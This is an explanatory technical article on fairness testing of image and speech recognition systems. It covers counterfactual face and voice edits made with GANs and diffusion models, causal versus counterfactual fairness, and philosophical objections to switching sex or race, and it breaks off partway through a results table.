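# Generated Test Inputs for Fairness Testing of Image and Speech Systems

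## Fairness tests for images and speech, and why inputs are generated

Fairness testing is a branch of software testing that checks whether a program treats people differently because of characteristics such as gender, race, age or accent. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, restricts the term to tests that run the software, which excludes manual inspection and formal proof. For software that recognises faces or transcribes speech, the inputs are pictures and recordings of people, and getting the right ones is much of the difficulty. The cases collected in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) include high-stakes uses such as automatically scored job interviews, where commercial speech recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers, and medical dictation, where recognisers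 make more errors on accented speech.

The system under test is the image or speech model that a tester checks for fairness. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or accent, that should not affect the system's output or error rate. A test input is a picture or recording that the tester feeds to the system, and an oracle is the rule for deciding whether the output counts as a failure. For a speech recogniser, the oracle can compare the transcript with the words the speaker read out. Often, though, there is no known right answer to compare with, as when a system scores a job applicant's voice.

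When testers don't know the correct output, they can check a metamorphic relation, which is an expected relation between outputs when the input changes in a known way. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 0.7 but does know that sin(x) and sin(π − x) must agree, so a program that gives different values for them has a bug. In fairness testing, the usual relation is that the output should stay the same when only the protected attribute changes.

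### The column that pictures and recordings lack

In a table this relation is easy to test. Aequitas, a tool that Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) presented in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, takes a row I describing a person, makes a copy I′ with a different value in the gender column, and gives both to the model f. If |f(I) − f(I′)| exceeds a threshold set by the user, the tool counts the row as discriminatory. It can also estimate how common such rows are by drawing K rows at random, counting the K′ that are discriminatory, and averaging K′/K over many trials. With K at 1,000, the average settled after about 400 trials. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) still starts by changing the protected column, and also updates any other columns that depend on it.

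A colour photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about three million numbers, none of which records the person's sex as a column in a table would. To get the equivalent of a second row that differs only in sex, a photographer would need the same person with a different beard, jaw and hairline and everything else unchanged. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this impossible in practice. They also point out that the sex column of a table usually holds a recorded fact about a person, whereas in a photograph the attribute is a set of visible traits, which tend to occur with others, such as hair length, that they do not cause.

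Lin and colleagues find no direct equivalent in speech to deleting a gendered word from a sentence or masking a face in a picture, because words, speaker identity, accent and emotion occupy the same stretch of time and the same frequencies in a waveform. Crude attempts to remove the speaker's identity tend to damage the speech as well. Speakers also differ in their timing. A system may cut off a person who pauses mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, as if they had finished, and that failure occurs before any word has been misrecognised.

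### Individual and group fairness

Two inputs meant to differ in the protected attribute and, at most, in what that attribute causes form a counterfactual pair. (Counterfactual fairness, the stricter ideal behind the name, concerns those causal consequences.) For tabular data, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, define an individual discriminatory instance as an input x for which some x′ exists with a different value of a protected attribute, identical values of all other attributes, and f(x) ≠ f(x′). In pictures and sound "identical" has to give way to "as close as the tester can get". An individual fairness violation is a counterfactual pair on which the system gives different outputs, and over N pairs the violation rate is

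V = (number of pairs with f(x) ≠ f(x′)) / N.

Group fairness is equality of a statistic across groups of people. If the statistic is the error rate E, the number of wrong outputs for a group divided by the number of inputs from that group, then the gap between groups a and b is

G = |E_a − E_b|.

Fairness can also be defined with other statistics. Statistical parity compares how often each group receives the favourable output, regardless of the correct answer. Equalized odds compares the groups' outputs among inputs that have the same correct answer.

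Suppose a tester gives a smile detector 1,000 counterfactual pairs, each showing a face as a woman and as a man, and the output differs within 80 of the pairs. The violation rate is 8%. The tester then runs the detector on ordinary photographs of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and it makes 120 errors on the women and 50 on the men. The error rates are 12% and 5%, a gap of 7 percentage points.

Neither figure determines the other. In each of the 80 changed pairs, the detector is right about one face and wrong about the other. If it is wrong about the woman in 40 pairs and about the man in the other 40, the errors cancel and the gap within the pairs is zero, even though 8% of the pairs are violations. If it is wrong about the woman in all 80, the gap is 8 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues give this kind of cancellation as a reason for testing individuals, because a group average can hide the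 fact that a model treats the same group in opposite ways in different situations.

The reverse also happens. If the edit leaves hair unchanged, a detector that relies on hair length may give the same answer for both faces in every pair and still do worse on women in general. Jung and colleagues found something similar when they trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With ordinary training, 10.26% of edited pairs changed output, and the equalized-odds gap between the sexes on the original photographs was 47.10 points. A training method that rewards equal outputs on both halves of a pair cut the share of changed pairs to 2.53%, but the gap rose to 51.01 points. For smile classifiers on LFW, another face collection, the method cut the share from 18.06% to 9.20%, while the gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74 points. The method did not improve group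 fairness in either experiment. However, the rises are small and the edited sets hold only 230 and 144 images, so it would be rash to conclude that the method makes group fairness worse.

Speech researchers mostly measure group fairness by word error rate: the substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend averaging within each speaker first, so that one talkative person does not stand for a whole group. They then express each group's rate relative to the overall rate,

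relative error = 100 × (group rate − overall rate) / overall rate,

and take the difference between the highest and the lowest value as the word-error-rate gap. With an overall rate of 10%, a group at 8% scores −20 and a group at 14% scores +40, so the gap is 60. This is a relative figure and should not be read as 60 percentage points.

In either field, someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a failure. Chen and colleagues note that requiring a gap of exactly zero would be too strict, and that engineers have little to guide them in setting a threshold. Tests on pairs have their own weakness here. According to *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025), methods that search for fairness violations typically report that some exist, without establishing whether the groups as a whole differ by more than chance.

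### Where collected data fall short

Group fairness needs no counterfactual pairs, so a tester could in principle measure it on ordinary photographs and recordings. One obstacle is confounding, where a second characteristic is correlated with the protected one. In Fair-speech, a public set of recordings, men had twice the word error rate of women, but Herron and colleagues point out that the men were also far more likely to be African American, and the original analysis did not separate gender from race. Background noise can also differ between groups. Such confounding may help explain why some published studies find that speech recognisers work worse for women than for men and others find the opposite. Face collections have similar problems. When Jung and colleagues edited faces from CelebA and LFW, they noticed that most of the feminine-looking ones wore makeup.

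The natural remedy is to compare people who match in everything else, but finding enough of them soon becomes difficult. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in word error rate takes about 35 speakers per group, if individual speakers vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 0.15. Two genders, four accents and three age bands make 24 combinations, which would require 840 speakers, and some of those combinations are rare in any population. Longer recordings of the same speakers help only up to a point, because they don't reduce the variation between speakers. Faces and voices also identify people, so collecting them requires consent and secure storage, and each further group adds the cost of recruiting, recording and labelling more people.

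A generator, meaning whatever produces the test inputs, can supply examples of the rare combinations and hold chosen factors fixed. With text-to-speech, which turns written text into spoken audio, every voice can read the same sentence, and this isolates the effect of the voice. It also removes any real differences between groups in vocabulary and grammar. Herron and colleagues warn that if such differences exist, a test on identical texts will mismeasure the bias people meet in practice.

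### How the generators work

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a latent code z, a vector of random numbers, into an image G(z). The discriminator D sees real and generated images and outputs the probability that an image is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Training adjusts D to increase the average of log D(x) over real images x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes, and adjusts G to decrease the second term. In the ideal end state, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and D can do no better than output ½. In practice, G may collapse and produce nearly the same image from many different codes, so that a tester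 would unknowingly sample a narrow range of faces. GANs are useful for fairness tests because arithmetic on the codes can change the images in meaningful ways. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes early experiments in which researchers took a base code, added the code for one concept, subtracted the code for another, and got an image that reflected the sum. An attribute direction is a direction in the space of codes along which mainly one visible attribute changes.

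A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe a forward process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that runs the other way. In the standard version, the training program takes a real image x₀, picks a step t, and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √(a_t) · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over something like a thousand steps. A network receives x_t and t and has to predict ε, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove a little of it at a time, so that coarse shapes appear first and details later. A text prompt can steer the process. One common method computes the prediction with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. The same principle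 works for audio, as *Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. Running the network many times is slower than a GAN's single pass, but the results can be better. When Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used both kinds of model to look for images that classifiers get wrong, GANs did well on simple pictures such as handwritten digits, and diffusion models produced more usable test images on complex photographs. Those were tests of accuracy, with no protected attribute involved.

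A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building sentences or other structured inputs. Each rule replaces a symbol with words or further symbols, and it applies wherever the symbol stands, whatever the neighbouring words. For example:

- SENTENCE → PERSON ACTION PLACE
- PERSON → "a woman" | "a man"
- ACTION → "is cooking" | "is reading" | "is repairing a car"
- PLACE → "at home" | "outdoors"

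A program starts from SENTENCE and picks alternatives until only words remain. This grammar yields 12 sentences, or six pairs that differ only in the person. Software testers have long used grammars to produce valid inputs at random. Some tools, such as GLADE (*Synthesizing Program Input Grammars*, 2016), infer the grammar from a program. *Active Learning of Input Grammars* (Höschele, Kampmann and Zeller, 2017) stresses that people can read such grammars and test generators can use them directly. A grammar doesn't produce pixels or sound by itself, so a test of an image or speech system needs a second tool to draw the scene or speak the sentence.

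A signal transformation applies a fixed formula to the numbers in an existing image or recording. It may brighten every pixel, add random noise to every audio sample, or filter out high frequencies. It involves no training, so it adds no bias from a generator's training data, and the tester knows exactly how the signal was changed. However, it cannot change a person's features in a photograph, such as the shape of their jaw.

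### Changing the person or changing the conditions

Chen and colleagues sort 100 papers, gathered up to May 2023, by how they obtain test inputs. Random, search-based and verification-based generation are used mainly for tabular data. The survey has separate categories for the methods used with text, images and speech, which are hand-written templates, grammars, GANs and signal transformations. It has no category for diffusion models, which would now be listed alongside GANs. Its example of a grammar-based method, ASTRAEA, tests language software. Chen and colleagues also note that speech recognition has received less attention than text or images.

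These categories name the tool, but what a test can show depends more on whether the transformation changes the protected attribute, a distinction the survey draws when discussing oracles. A tester who changes a face from male to female, or has a second voice read the same sentence, produces a counterfactual pair. The oracle is that the output should not change, so no one needs to know the right answer. This works only if the edit changes nothing else that affects the output. If the new face is also smiling more broadly, the edit has caused attribute leakage, an unintended change in another attribute. The result may be a false alarm, which is a reported violation caused by a defect in the test input rather than by the system under test.

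The alternative is to keep the people as they are, change the conditions, and compare how much each group's results worsen. AequeVox, a 2022 tool that the survey describes, applies eight transformations, such as noise and filters, to recordings from different groups and compares how much each group's error rate rises. If noise raises one group's error rate from 5% to 8% and another's from 10% to 20%, the rises are 3 and 10 points. The tool reports a fairness bug if the difference between them, here 7 points, exceeds a set threshold. Another study applied digital makeup to photographs of men and women and compared how much accuracy deepfake detectors lost for each group. These tests don't alter anyone's gender or accent, which removes that source of leakage. However, the tester needs real recordings or photographs from every group, with correct answers, and any confounding in that collection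 affects the result. For example, if one group's recordings were noisier to begin with, added noise may raise its error rate more for that reason alone.

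## What it means to change only a protected attribute

Two rules govern what may differ between the inputs in a counterfactual pair besides the protected attribute. Under causal fairness, as software testers use the term, the tester changes only the protected attribute, and the output must stay the same. Under counterfactual fairness, the tester also changes whatever the attribute causes. The same program can pass under one rule and fail under the other, and in a picture it is often unclear which traits an attribute causes.

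### Causal and counterfactual fairness

*Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (2017), which introduced the testing tool Themis, calls a program fair with respect to a characteristic if changing only that characteristic never changes the output. For example, software that recommends prison sentences is fair with respect to race if any two people who differ only in race get the same recommendation. Aequitas applies this rule when it changes the gender column and keeps the rest of the row the same.

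Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start instead from a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what. The model contains the protected attribute A, the person's other observed features X, and background factors U that neither A nor X causes. An equation for each observed variable gives its value from its direct causes and the background factors. With such a model one can work out what a person would have been like with a different value of A:

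1. Abduction: infer the likely background factors U from what is known about the person.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with the new value a′.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on A, keeping U as inferred.

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every output y and every possible value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The left side describes predictions for the person as they are, and the right side those for the same person after the change. On a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) describes this operation as fixing A, removing any arrows into it, and passing the change on to all its descendants.

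Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose that X = U + A, where X is the preference for red cars, U is aggressiveness, and A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. A member with U = 2 then has X = 3. Two possible ways of predicting this person's risk behave as follows:

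| Predictor | Actual prediction | Flip A, keep X at 3 | Flip A, recompute X as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| X − A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

An insurer that uses X alone passes the test for causal fairness because it does not use race. It still charges this driver more than it would charge the same driver outside the group. An insurer that uses X − A recovers the driver's aggressiveness and is counterfactually fair, but it fails the test for causal fairness. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model, fitting a predictor to both race and car colour amounts to predicting from aggressiveness.

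Surveys often confuse the two rules. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the counterfactual world as one in which only the protected attribute has changed, "everything else remaining equal". *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) calls for equal predictions for people with the same relevant features. Both descriptions fit causal fairness, but each survey prints the formula for counterfactual fairness beside its description. In the car example, a tester following the description would reach the opposite verdict from one following the formula.

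### Organs, beards, hair and makeup

A protected attribute shows in a picture only through visible traits. If a tester holds all of those traits fixed, the picture does not change. A strict test of causal fairness is therefore possible only when the system also receives the attribute as a separate input, such as a patient's age typed into a form. Otherwise, the tester has to decide which traits go with the attribute, and different decisions produce different test pairs.

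Age affects the relative size of a person's organs, so a chest scan edited to look older should show organs of a different size. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) give this example in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* and argue that a test is unrealistic if it ignores this link. But if the diagnosis changes along with the organs, the system may be right, because organ size can matter medically. Kusner and colleagues mention path-specific versions of their definition that allow some effects of the attribute to influence the output, but someone still has to decide which effects are acceptable.

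Beards depend on sex, so turning a bearded man into a woman means removing the beard. The reverse edit has no single correct result, because a woman's photograph contains no evidence of whether she would have shaved as a man, and the abduction step cannot infer it. In the causal graph, the effect runs only from sex to facial hair, so adding a moustache to a woman leaves her sex unchanged. Dash and colleagues note that CausalGAN, an earlier generator, could produce women with moustaches.

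It is harder to decide whether hair length should change with gender. Jung and colleagues treat it as correlated with visible sex characteristics but not caused by them, since a beard or a heavy jaw doesn't affect hair length. On that view, a woman with long hair should become a man with long hair. However, a tester interested in gender as a social role could treat gender as a cause of hair length, because custom leads many women to wear their hair long, and the edit should then shorten the hair. The same applies to makeup. Both approaches are valid, but only the second includes the effect of gendered customs in what it measures.

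The choice also arises in speech tests, which hold vocabulary fixed when every synthetic voice reads the same sentence. If growing up in a region shapes both people's accents and their vocabulary, counterfactual fairness would require the vocabulary to change with the accent.

### ImageCFGen

Dash and colleagues built a generator, ImageCFGen, that follows a causal graph explicitly. The user supplies the graph, and the program estimates its equations from labelled photographs. In the graph Young → Grey Hair → image, for example, it learns a function Grey Hair = g(Young, ε), where ε stands for all other influences on hair colour. To make a photograph x with attributes a look older, it takes four steps:

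1. Encode. A network E converts the photograph and its attributes into a latent code, z = E(x, a), which should capture whatever the attributes leave out, such as pose.
2. Intervene. The program removes any arrows leading into Young and sets Young to "no".
3. Propagate. It recomputes Grey Hair from the new value of Young, using the same ε as before, then recomputes anything that depends on Grey Hair, and so on. The result is a new list of attributes, a_c.
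4. Decode. A generator G produces the counterfactual image, x_c = G(z, a_c).

Encoding corresponds to abduction, intervening to action, and the last two steps to prediction. Dash and colleagues prove that the result is a valid counterfactual if the graph is correct, the data determine the equations uniquely, and both networks are perfect. These are strong conditions. Two causal models can agree on every possible observation and experiment and still imply different counterfactuals.

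The method can be checked on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are brighter by construction. Changing the thickness also changed the brightness, and changing the digit changed neither, as the causal graph requires. The median error was 0.408 for thickness and 10.7 for brightness, compared with 0.253 and 12.5 for an earlier method, DeepSCM. There is no true counterfactual to measure against for faces. People rated the edited faces as real about as often as unedited reconstructions, which is evidence that the edits are realistic but not that the causal graph is right.

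To test a classifier, Dash and colleagues compare its outputs for x_c and a reconstruction of the photograph, x_r = G(E(x, a), a), rather than the photograph x itself. The encoder and generator lose some detail even when no attribute changes, so a difference between the outputs for x and x_c could come from the lost detail. The reconstruction and the counterfactual come from the same latent code, so only the attributes differ. However, the test shows how the classifier treats reconstructed faces, which may not be how it treats photographs.

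Their bias measure for a classifier with outputs 0 and 1 is

bias = p_up − p_down,

where p_up is the share of images on which the output rises from 0 for the reconstruction to 1 for the counterfactual, and p_down is the share on which it falls from 1 to 0. The bias runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the edit pushes outputs towards 1. In 2020 they applied it to a classifier trained to label celebrity faces as attractive or not, using 10,000 test images. Giving people brown hair and pale skin changed 18.6% of the outputs, and 94.2% of those changes were from "not attractive" to "attractive". The bias is therefore 0.186 × (0.942 − 0.058) = 0.164. Brown hair alone gave only 0.041, so most of the effect came from adding pale skin.

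The measure can also miss violations. Brightening the images changed 19.2% of the outputs, more than any of the edits to people, but changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out, leaving a bias of −0.001. Contrary to the argument in an appendix to the paper, zero bias averaged over many images does not imply counterfactual fairness, because Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness for each individual. Testers should also report the share of changed pairs.

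The main experiment on faces made little use of the causal graph, because it edited hair colour, pale skin and bangs, none of which causes another in the graph. A further experiment used a graph in which youth affects grey hair. Dash and colleagues chose not to edit the attribute "Male", because social perceptions of gender are inconsistent and they saw no way to draw a causal graph free of those biases. They describe the method as an early prototype, unsuitable for deployment.

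### CelebA-CF and LFW-CF

Jung and colleagues did edit sex, making two sets of counterfactual pairs, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, from the photographs in CelebA and LFW. They posted the paper in July 2026, but the experiments probably date from about 2024, because they used GPT-4o, a language model from that year, and their newest references are also from 2024.

The test set began as 720 photographs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, with equal numbers of women and men and balanced labels ("blond" or not for CelebA, "smiling" or not for LFW). InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits photographs according to written instructions, then edited each one using the prompt "turn the woman into a man" or its reverse. Five annotators judged whether each edit was correct, and a pair of original and edited photographs stayed in the set if at least three approved. Only 230 of the 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of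 the 632 LFW pairs remained.

The annotators had a list of ten features that could change. Nine were sex characteristics: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. The tenth was makeup, which Jung and colleagues say is not a sex characteristic. They included it because InstructPix2Pix tended to remove makeup when it edited feminine features, and the annotators would otherwise have rejected pairs for that reason alone. Makeup can therefore differ within a pair, while hair length is meant to stay fixed, although custom links both to gender in much the same way. Anyone testing a classifier with these pairs will count a reaction to lipstick as a response to sex.

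The annotators also rejected edits unevenly. In CelebA they rejected 57% of edits that started from a woman and 80% of those that started from a man. With 360 photographs of each, that leaves roughly 155 pairs that began with a woman and 72 with a man, so results on CelebA-CF come mostly from women edited to look like men. For LFW the paper gives rejection rates of 70% and 69%, which are inconsistent with its totals, because keeping 144 of 632 pairs means rejecting 77%.

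Five other annotators then checked the surviving pairs. They found that the sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Three other traits (blond hair, grey hair and smiling) had stayed the same in an average of 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs. These are good figures, but an average over three traits doesn't show how often the smile itself changed, and those pairs are false alarms when testing a smile detector.

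These pairs let Jung and colleagues compare two measures for the same classifier. The first is the violation rate, which they call counterfactual disparity. The second is the equalized-odds gap, the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gives a particular output for people with the same correct answer. They measured this gap on the original test photographs. All figures below are percentages or percentage points, averaged over four training runs.

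| Training method | CelebA: disparity | CelebA: gap | LFW: disparity | LFW: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.26 | 47.10 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Edited photographs added to the training data | 4.65 | 44.71 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.53 | 51.01 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| SenSeI | 8.00 | 52.32 | 16.09 | 9.23 |
| LASSI | 9.69 | 31.79 | not tested | not tested |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.44 | 13.23 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

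Counterfactual pairing, described earlier, rewards equal outputs on both halves of a pair by penalising the squared distance between the network's internal representations of the two images. SenSeI and LASSI are older methods for treating similar individuals alike. On CelebA, the gap was 3.91 points wider with counterfactual pairing than with ordinary training, but the gap under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 5.57 points across runs, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

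### The theorem about a correlated trait

Earlier work on tabular data found that counterfactual fairness can guarantee group fairness. Jung and colleagues argue that this guarantee fails for images because the visible signs of sex, unlike the sex column of a table, can be correlated with traits they don't cause, such as hair length.

They divide the information in an image into three parts. For a smile detector, X_Y is the part that shows the correct answer, such as the mouth. X_A shows the protected attribute, such as the jaw and beard. X_G shows a trait G, such as hair length, that is correlated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. For a counterfactually fair classifier, the theorem states that

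|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) · max |P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|,

where the sum runs over the possible values of X_Y and the maximum over any two values X_G and X_G′. The left side is the difference between the sexes among people with the same correct answer. The right side is the largest change in output that different hair could cause, averaged over the different mouths.

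A counterfactually fair classifier ignores X_A, so its output depends only on the mouth and the hair. The theorem assumes that, among people with the same correct answer, mouths look alike for both sexes. Any difference in output between the sexes in that group must therefore come from hair, and it can't be larger than the largest effect hair can have.

Suppose a detector recognises 95% of smiles on people with long hair and 85% on people with short hair, and its output doesn't depend on jaws or beards. Editing the jaw or beard but not the hair never changes the output, so the violation rate is zero. If 80% of women and 20% of men have long hair, the detector recognises 93% of women's smiles (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 85) and 87% of men's. The gap is 6 points, and the theorem's limit is 10. If women and men had the same mix of hair lengths, there would be no gap, even though the detector's accuracy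 would still depend on hair length. The theorem therefore gives an upper limit on the gap but doesn't predict its size.

Its assumptions suit classifying smiles better than classifying blond hair, because the same hair shows both the colour the classifier must recognise and the length it should ignore.

To test the explanation, Jung and colleagues used SDEdit, another diffusion-based editor, to lengthen or shorten the hair in 160 CelebA photographs. The output changed in 15.27% of cases after ordinary training and in 20.37% after counterfactual pairing. They suggest that a network that can no longer use one easy clue relies more on another. They also built an artificial data set from small pictures of objects and animals, with random noise as the protected attribute and a contrast change as the correlated one, so that they could control the strength of the correlation. Counterfactual pairing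 kept the disparity low throughout, but the gap between groups widened as the correlation grew.

Their remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation, starts from an ordinarily trained network, which relies less on hair than one trained by pairing. The method averages that network's representations of the two halves of each pair and trains a new network to reproduce the average for both halves. On CelebA the gap fell from 47.10 to 13.23 points, far more than the variation between runs, and the share of outputs that changed with hair length fell to 10.85%. Accuracy dropped from 95.53% to 93.08%. The fall in the gap is better evidence for the role of hair than the small rise under pairing, though distillation may also have reduced the network's reliance on other correlated traits.

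For a tester, the practical lesson is to edit correlated traits such as hair length separately.

### The objection that sex and race cannot be switched

All these methods treat sex or race as a variable that someone can set to another value while its meaning stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a mistake about what such categories are. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

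1. A causal graph assumes modularity: each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, which one could alter without disturbing the others.
2. A graph with a node for sex therefore assumes that sex exists apart from its supposed effects, and would still mean what it means now if those effects were different.
3. Many of these supposed effects are in fact part of what makes sex a social category. They constitute it and are not caused by it.
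4. Altering something that constitutes a category alters the category, so one can't change or hold fixed such features and still be studying the same thing.
5. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of these social meanings, and would not be one if sex were a mere bodily trait.
6. A comparison that strips sex of its social meanings therefore can't settle whether a practice discriminates.

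The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A cause comes before its effect and exists independently of it, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. Two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it, and removing one hydrogen atom leaves hydroxide. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex to being Catholic. It would be odd to say that Catholicism causes belief in the resurrection, or to ask what effect Catholicism has once that belief and Sunday Mass are taken away. In speech, an accent similarly consists of its pronunciation, rhythm and intonation, so nothing is left to switch once those are removed.

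The example for the fifth premise is an imagined admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it resembles sex discrimination only if earlobes also shape people's schooling, careers and social standing.

The argument allows for unusual individuals. Some Catholics reject the Pope's authority, and a researcher could describe such an applicant to an employer and observe the reaction. Similarly, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can accept that someone can edit a photograph and record what a classifier does, but they dispute that the comparison isolates the effect of sex. Their objection is stronger for some traits than others. Makeup and career choice are plausibly part of gender as a social category, while jaw shape is easier to regard as a bodily effect of sex.

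Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about race by elimination. Imagining a person as another race requires an account of what race is. Sceptics hold that races don't exist, which leaves nothing to switch. Social constructivists hold that race is a position created by history and power, which Kasirzadeh and Smart think can't be varied apart from that context. Biological essentialists hold that race is a set of inherited physical traits, which would permit a switch, but this view is scientifically outdated and risks reinforcing the associations that fairness research is meant to remove.

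They add that there is no neutral way to choose which imagined world is most similar to the real one. The answer may depend on whether a person's neighbourhood stays fixed when their race is changed. At times they describe counterfactual fairness as if everything else about the person had to stay the same, which is the rule for causal fairness. But they also discuss the proper version, and ask how anyone knows what does not depend on race. The disagreement over hair length and makeup is an example of this problem.

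The step about constructivism seems the weakest. If race is partly a matter of how people treat those who look or sound a certain way, even a constructivist can sensibly run an experiment that changes the look or sound and observes the treatment.

### Testing cues instead of identities

That is essentially how testers reply. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) used a GAN to change traits such as beards and makeup and checked whether a smile classifier's output changed. They accept the criticism of counterfactuals about social groups but say it doesn't apply to them, because they manipulate observable characteristics. They write that a beard may be strongly correlated with a gender identity but neither constitutes the group nor is determined by it.

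Kusner and colleagues had already suggested that researchers could experiment on the perception of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this because there is no universally agreed perception of race. Perceptions do vary, but testers can measure them by asking people what race they see in each face, as some later work does. The answers describe those raters' perceptions, not the identity of the person shown.

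Like Dash and colleagues, Denton and colleagues declined to edit the attribute "Male". CelebA labels everyone as male or not male, and its celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. Moving along a "Male" direction in the space of latent codes would have changed all the features that happen to occur together in those photographs, and publishing the results could have suggested that men and women ought to look that way. They recommend editing only observable facial characteristics.

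Even attributes like makeup are hard to change one at a time. Moving a latent code along the makeup direction sometimes also added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. The generator has learned that makeup and certain hairstyles occur together, but Denton and colleagues warn that its latent codes do not model causes and that it would be nonsensical to conclude that one produces the other. A tester may therefore attribute a change in the tested system's output to makeup when the change in hair caused it.

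The reply about cues works for a modest claim. If a smile detector changes its output when a face gains a beard, and nothing else relevant has changed, the detector is faulty regardless of what sex is. Calling that fault sex discrimination also requires explaining what beards have to do with sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would look for the explanation in the social meaning of beards, and might well argue that beards help constitute the group.

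Kasirzadeh and Smart offer a checklist for anyone who uses such comparisons. It covers which conception of race or gender the designers have adopted, whom they consulted, what they hold fixed and why, and whether their choices could cause harm. Jung and colleagues provide some of this information in the list of ten features they gave their annotators. Readers can see which traits were allowed to change and can disagree with specific choices, such as how makeup was treated.

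## Editing faces with generative adversarial networks

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers made counterfactual pairs of faces by moving a latent code along an attribute direction, by giving a decoder network a separate input for the attribute, or by translating photographs of one group into photographs of another. Newer tests mostly use diffusion models, but the older methods are simple enough that one can calculate how a faulty edit distorts a test's results.

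### Finding an attribute direction

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, the first version of their paper on smile classifiers, found directions for attributes such as heavy makeup as follows:

1. Train a GAN on CelebA photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. Its latent codes have 128 entries, each drawn from a standard normal distribution.
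2. Train an encoder E to recover the code of a generated image, by minimising the average of ‖z − E(G(z))‖². This step is necessary because CelebA's labels belong to photographs, which have no latent codes of their own.
3. Encode 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it.
4. Fit a linear classifier to 80% of these codes and check it on the rest. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in 128 dimensions. The attribute direction d is the vector of length 1 at right angles to that boundary.
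5. Draw a new random code z, compute z′ = z + αd, and generate the pair G(z) and G(z′).

Random codes have a standard deviation of 1 along any direction, so a step of α = 1 moves an average face to about the 84th percentile for makeup. This strengthens the attribute but often does not fully switch it.

Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in CelebA, so a makeup direction computed from unbalanced photographs would also partly encode smiling. Denton and colleagues therefore chose photographs in which smiling and the label "Male" were each equally common with and without the attribute being studied.

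### The test of a smile classifier

The system under test was a neural network that Denton and colleagues had trained on CelebA to recognise smiles. It was right about 89.3% of photographs. The oracle was that its output should not change with makeup, facial hair or apparent age. If f(x) is the network's estimate of the probability that image x shows a smile, its sensitivity to a direction d is

S(d) = average of f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)) over random codes z.

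Denton and colleagues also counted how often the yes-or-no answer changed, separately for faces the network had first classified as smiling and as not smiling. The table shows those results for a step of 1, alongside the network's error rates on real photographs with and without each attribute. All figures are percentages.

| Attribute | Edit: smiling to not smiling | Edit: not smiling to smiling | Photographs: false smiles, with / without | Photographs: missed smiles, with / without |
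|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1.7 | 16.3 | 17.5 / 12.1 | 4.2 / 11.3 |
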